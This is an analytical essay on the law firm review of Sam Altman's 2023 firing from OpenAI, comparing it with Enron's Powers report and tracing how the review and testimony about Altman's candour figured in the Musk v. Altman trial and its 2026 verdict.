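The Enron case began much as OpenAI's did. In October 2001 the energy company's directors set up a special committee led by William Powers, the dean of the University of Texas law school, with Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering as its counsel. In February 2002 the committee released a report of about 200 pages. The report examined, deal by deal, the partnerships that Enron had used to hide losses, and gave the amounts that individual executives had made from them, including at least $30 million for the chief financial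 officer, Andrew Fastow. It criticised the board that had commissioned it and explained the limits of the committee's work, including that the committee could not compel witnesses to talk. One of the committee's three members had been an Enron director during the events, and the report attributes the passages judging the board to the other two alone.

A reader who disagreed with Powers could therefore point to the parts they disputed and see who had judged whom. In OpenAI's case, readers have to piece together who judged whom from staff messages and press reports.

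Enron, however, was a bankrupt public company whose shareholders had lost billions. Congress and federal prosecutors were investigating, and the directors had little left to protect. OpenAI in March 2024 was a growing private company trying to keep its staff and investors calm, and companies in that position usually keep such findings private. The comparison shows that a board and its lawyers can produce a detailed public account when they want to or have to, but not that OpenAI broke with normal practice.

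### The case for keeping findings unwritten

A committee can have respectable reasons to prefer briefings. This one had to decide whether Altman should stay. To do that, Taylor and Summers needed to hear the findings and question the lawyers, which they could do in a meeting. No general rule of company law required a formal report.

Litigation is probably the strongest reason to avoid a full written report. Musk had sued OpenAI about a week before the summary came out, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation was still open. A report listing every complaint against Altman would have been the first thing an opposing lawyer asked for. Attorney-client privilege would normally protect it, but privilege can fail, and a company that publishes part of its lawyers' work risks losing protection for the rest. A written report could also have leaked.

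Another argument for withholding the report is that employees may say less about their boss if they expect to read their words in the press, and that a published accusation can ruin someone who has had no chance to answer it in court. The argument is weaker than usual here if, as one witness said, WilmerHale did not offer witnesses confidentiality. An investigator can also leave names out of a report.

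Most of these are reasons not to publish a report, and they do little to explain why nobody wrote one. Privilege covers written memoranda as well as conversations. A report kept in the board's files would not have exposed any witness to the public, and directors who joined later could have read the findings themselves. A lawyer who has to write down the evidence for a conclusion may also notice that there is less of it than there seemed to be in conversation. The committee gave up these benefits to reduce the risk of leaks and subpoenas.

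Going without a written report might be a sensible tradeoff for an ordinary private company, but OpenAI, with its public mission, was asking for more trust. Farrow suggested that lawmakers could require written public records of internal investigations. Such a rule would prevent a board from forgoing a written report, as OpenAI's apparently did, but some boards might then choose not to investigate at all.

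## How the review was treated in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, claiming they had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business that enriched insiders. The firing mattered to the case because the charity's own directors had accused Altman of dishonesty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from former insiders to attack Altman's credibility.

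### How the firing came into the case

In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing. He agreed that they were relevant to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, 2025). He also granted Musk's request for evidence about Altman's and Brockman's alleged conflicts of interest (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025). Relevance does not override attorney-client privilege, so the order did not by itself require OpenAI to disclose what WilmerHale had told the Special Committee.

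Lawyers also questioned the main witnesses under oath before the trial. At Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025, his own lawyer objected that how the prior Board had handled the firing had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, replied that the magistrate had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. That ruling had forced OpenAI to produce documents.

Eddy then asked Sutskever about the review, and he said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He remembered being interviewed by their law firm but not its name. Asked whether he had any reason to question the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" and agreed that he could not evaluate it. His testimony gave OpenAI a little support on the committee's independence but none on the quality of its work. It also confirms that the investigators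 spoke to the director who had written the most detailed case against Altman.

### Musk's motion and the judge's ruling

On 24 February 2026 Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep the review from the jury, in a pretrial request called a motion in limine. They argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary of the review while limiting scrutiny of its scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent firm instead of weighing the facts themselves.

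The first argument was that OpenAI could use privilege to let the jury hear the favourable part of the review and withhold anything that might undercut it. An OpenAI witness might testify that WilmerHale had investigated the firing and that the board had relied on its findings. If Musk's lawyers then asked what WilmerHale had concluded about Altman's honesty, OpenAI could claim privilege and refuse to answer.

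*Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the two sides exchanged briefs the next day on the firing and other disputed evidence. The judge's ruling did not describe OpenAI's reply, but the testimony she later barred and Eddy's questions to Sutskever both suggest that OpenAI wanted to show it had relied on an independent investigation by a respected firm. There is a fair argument for letting a jury hear that, because directors normally get credit for taking professional advice, and jurors who heard only the old accusations might assume that the new board had ignored them.

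On 25 March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted part of Musk's motion in *Pretrial Order No. 2*. She let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, a fact she called "neither surprising nor controversial". But she barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied.

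She also saw no basis to admit five exhibits attached to the motion: the resolutions for the board to adopt, the press release announcing the results, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Murati. The headline *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) is therefore nearly right, though jurors could still learn that OpenAI had taken legal advice.

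She reasoned that if OpenAI strengthened its case by describing the scope or nature of the investigation, Musk would be entitled to attack both, and the court would have to hold "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not decide whether WilmerHale's review was sound, independent or thorough. Musk had also objected that the evidence was hearsay (out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert) and that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively, but she did not base her decision on either objection.

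The same order limited Musk's evidence about the firing, so jurors would mostly have to rely on people who had been there. Gonzalez Rogers excluded as hearsay a *Wall Street Journal* article about the firing, along with the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted or responded to the article. She allowed questions to Toner and McCauley about their own article in *The Economist*.

The jury did hear one complaint about the review. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director called by Musk's lawyers, testified on 6 May about the aftermath of the firing. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that she was most concerned that the firm OpenAI hired had not told the public what really happened. The judge's restriction covered only defence witnesses, so it did not apply to her. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children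 with him. Her complaint is better aimed at the Special Committee, which decided what to publish.

### Evidence about the loss of trust

Under oath, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley each described what lay behind the "breakdown in trust" that the summary had left unexplained.

Before the firing, Sutskever had sent his fellow directors D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He confirmed the memo at trial on 11 May (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had little to gain financially from damaging its chief executive.

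Much of the memo was second-hand, and on many points its reliability depends on Murati's account. Sutskever testified in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had not contacted several of the people it named as witnesses, saying it "didn't occur to me". Some of the evidence was first-hand, as he said Altman had told him and a senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board that was not obviously friendly to Altman.

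Jurors watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). When asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "not always", as quoted in Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati now runs a rival AI company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, so it is hard to attribute her testimony to hostility. Her testimony also supports WilmerHale's finding that the directors hoped to ease internal management problems.

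Toner saw first-hand how Altman dealt with the board, and her testimony repeated her public account of a long pattern of behaviour. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* includes extracts from her deposition with details that the summary lacks. She said that in April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflicts of interest had grown too large and D'Angelo should leave the board, although he had no such conflict under the standard they had recently agreed. She also said that Altman promised to talk to D'Angelo about D'Angelo's problems with the staff, but she later learned that Altman had not tried to resolve them.

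Toner also described how the directors found out that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and emailed the board and Altman, and the answer came out in the replies. Until then, Altman had sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Toner's account concerned information that a board would need to supervise him, not just a loss of rapport.

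McCauley agreed that six incidents listed by a lawyer had contributed to the firing. In one, Altman allegedly claimed, falsely, that she had said Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley knew firsthand what she had said, but she would have had to learn of Altman's claim from someone else. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave, so Altman may have had his backing but not McCauley's.

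Another of the six was Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release. Toner repeated that she had learned of the release from Twitter, and Zilis, also a director at the time, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Taylor and Summers had played down the launch in their 2024 reply to Toner. Zilis's evidence suggests that directors objected well before the firing and did not raise the issue only to justify it afterward.

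This testimony strongly supports WilmerHale's findings that trust had broken down and that the November 17 statement reflected the directors' real reasons. It also goes beyond the summary, because Murati, Toner and Sutskever described their own dealings with Altman in which they thought he had been less than truthful. It neither supports nor undermines the finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal", because nobody at the trial explained what standard WilmerHale had applied.

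### Evidence about safety

This evidence is harder to reconcile with the summary's finding that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Four of McCauley's six incidents involved safety oversight. She agreed that Altman had stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board, that he had told directors an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that he had failed to disclose that GPT-4 was tested in India without that board's review. The fourth was his alleged claim that OpenAI's legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the review.

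On GPT-4 Turbo, McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots. Sutskever included the matter in his memo, also relying on what Murati had given him. Of the three, only Murati gave a first-hand account. She testified that Altman had told her about the supposed legal advice, that she had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and that Altman's statement was untrue. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.

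These incidents concern oversight, not necessarily a dangerous product, so they need not contradict WilmerHale's finding, but they could still be serious. Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, their paid expert witness on nonprofits, about the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. Schizer said that if Altman had skipped the review and lied about it, a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, said Schizer's opinions were repeatedly wrong.

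Sutskever came closest to contradicting WilmerHale. At trial, he explained his decision to remove Altman by saying that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to developing AI safely, as paraphrased by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That was a concern about Altman himself, while WilmerHale's finding was about product safety. His testimony is compatible with the finding if it is read narrowly, but anyone who took the finding to mean that safety had no part in the dispute was misled.

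### Evidence about haste

Of WilmerHale's conclusions, its criticism of the prior Board's procedure has the strongest support, which comes from people who had themselves complained about Altman. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", which he blamed on the directors' inexperience in board matters. He did not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to the witnesses his memo suggested. In hindsight, he said, second-hand knowledge was an invitation to investigate further.

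He also said he had kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." This confirms that Altman had no chance to answer. It also gives the directors a motive that the summary omits, since a board that thinks its chief executive will manipulate an inquiry has some reason to act before he hears of it. The board could still have hired investigators quietly or questioned the people named in the memo.

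Murati criticized the board more sharply, saying it "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the firing. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. WilmerHale found that the directors did not foresee the upheaval, and Sutskever confirmed this at least for himself, saying he had not thought employees would feel strongly either way. He later supported Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, but he did not say that he had come to believe Altman's account.

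### How Altman and Taylor answered

Altman took the stand on 12 May and told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. When Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, raised Sutskever's accusation of lying, Altman disagreed with the description and said there had clearly been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The phrase is almost identical to the one in the summary, and neither identifies the cause of the breakdown.

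Molo also asked Altman whether he always told the truth. Altman replied that there were surely times in his life when he had not (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson. His denial that he meant to deceive the board deserves weight because only he knows his intentions directly, but someone can give directors a false picture without intending to. The documents and the people he spoke to are better evidence about the disputed statements.

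In testimony about his return, Altman said he had insisted on a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice reported. Two members of that board then oversaw the investigation of his conduct. In her deposition, McCauley said she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him as a director before the firing. She recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor had told D'Angelo he had known Altman for a very long time. Her recollection is second-hand, and Sutskever said he had no such doubts, but it gives a more specific reason for concern than how the new board was chosen.

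Taylor began testifying on 11 May and finished the next morning. He was better placed than almost anyone to explain WilmerHale's findings, but the judge's order largely confined him to saying that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. KTVU and Wang both covered his testimony but quoted nothing he said about the firing.

### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested they would struggle, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

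The legal ground was the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), jurors found that Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, so his three years to sue had run out. The prior Board fired Altman later, in November 2023, so the jury could reach its verdict without deciding whether he had misled the directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him. Those questions might have stayed open even if Musk had sued in time, because his claims were about the misuse of a charity and the profits people had made from it.
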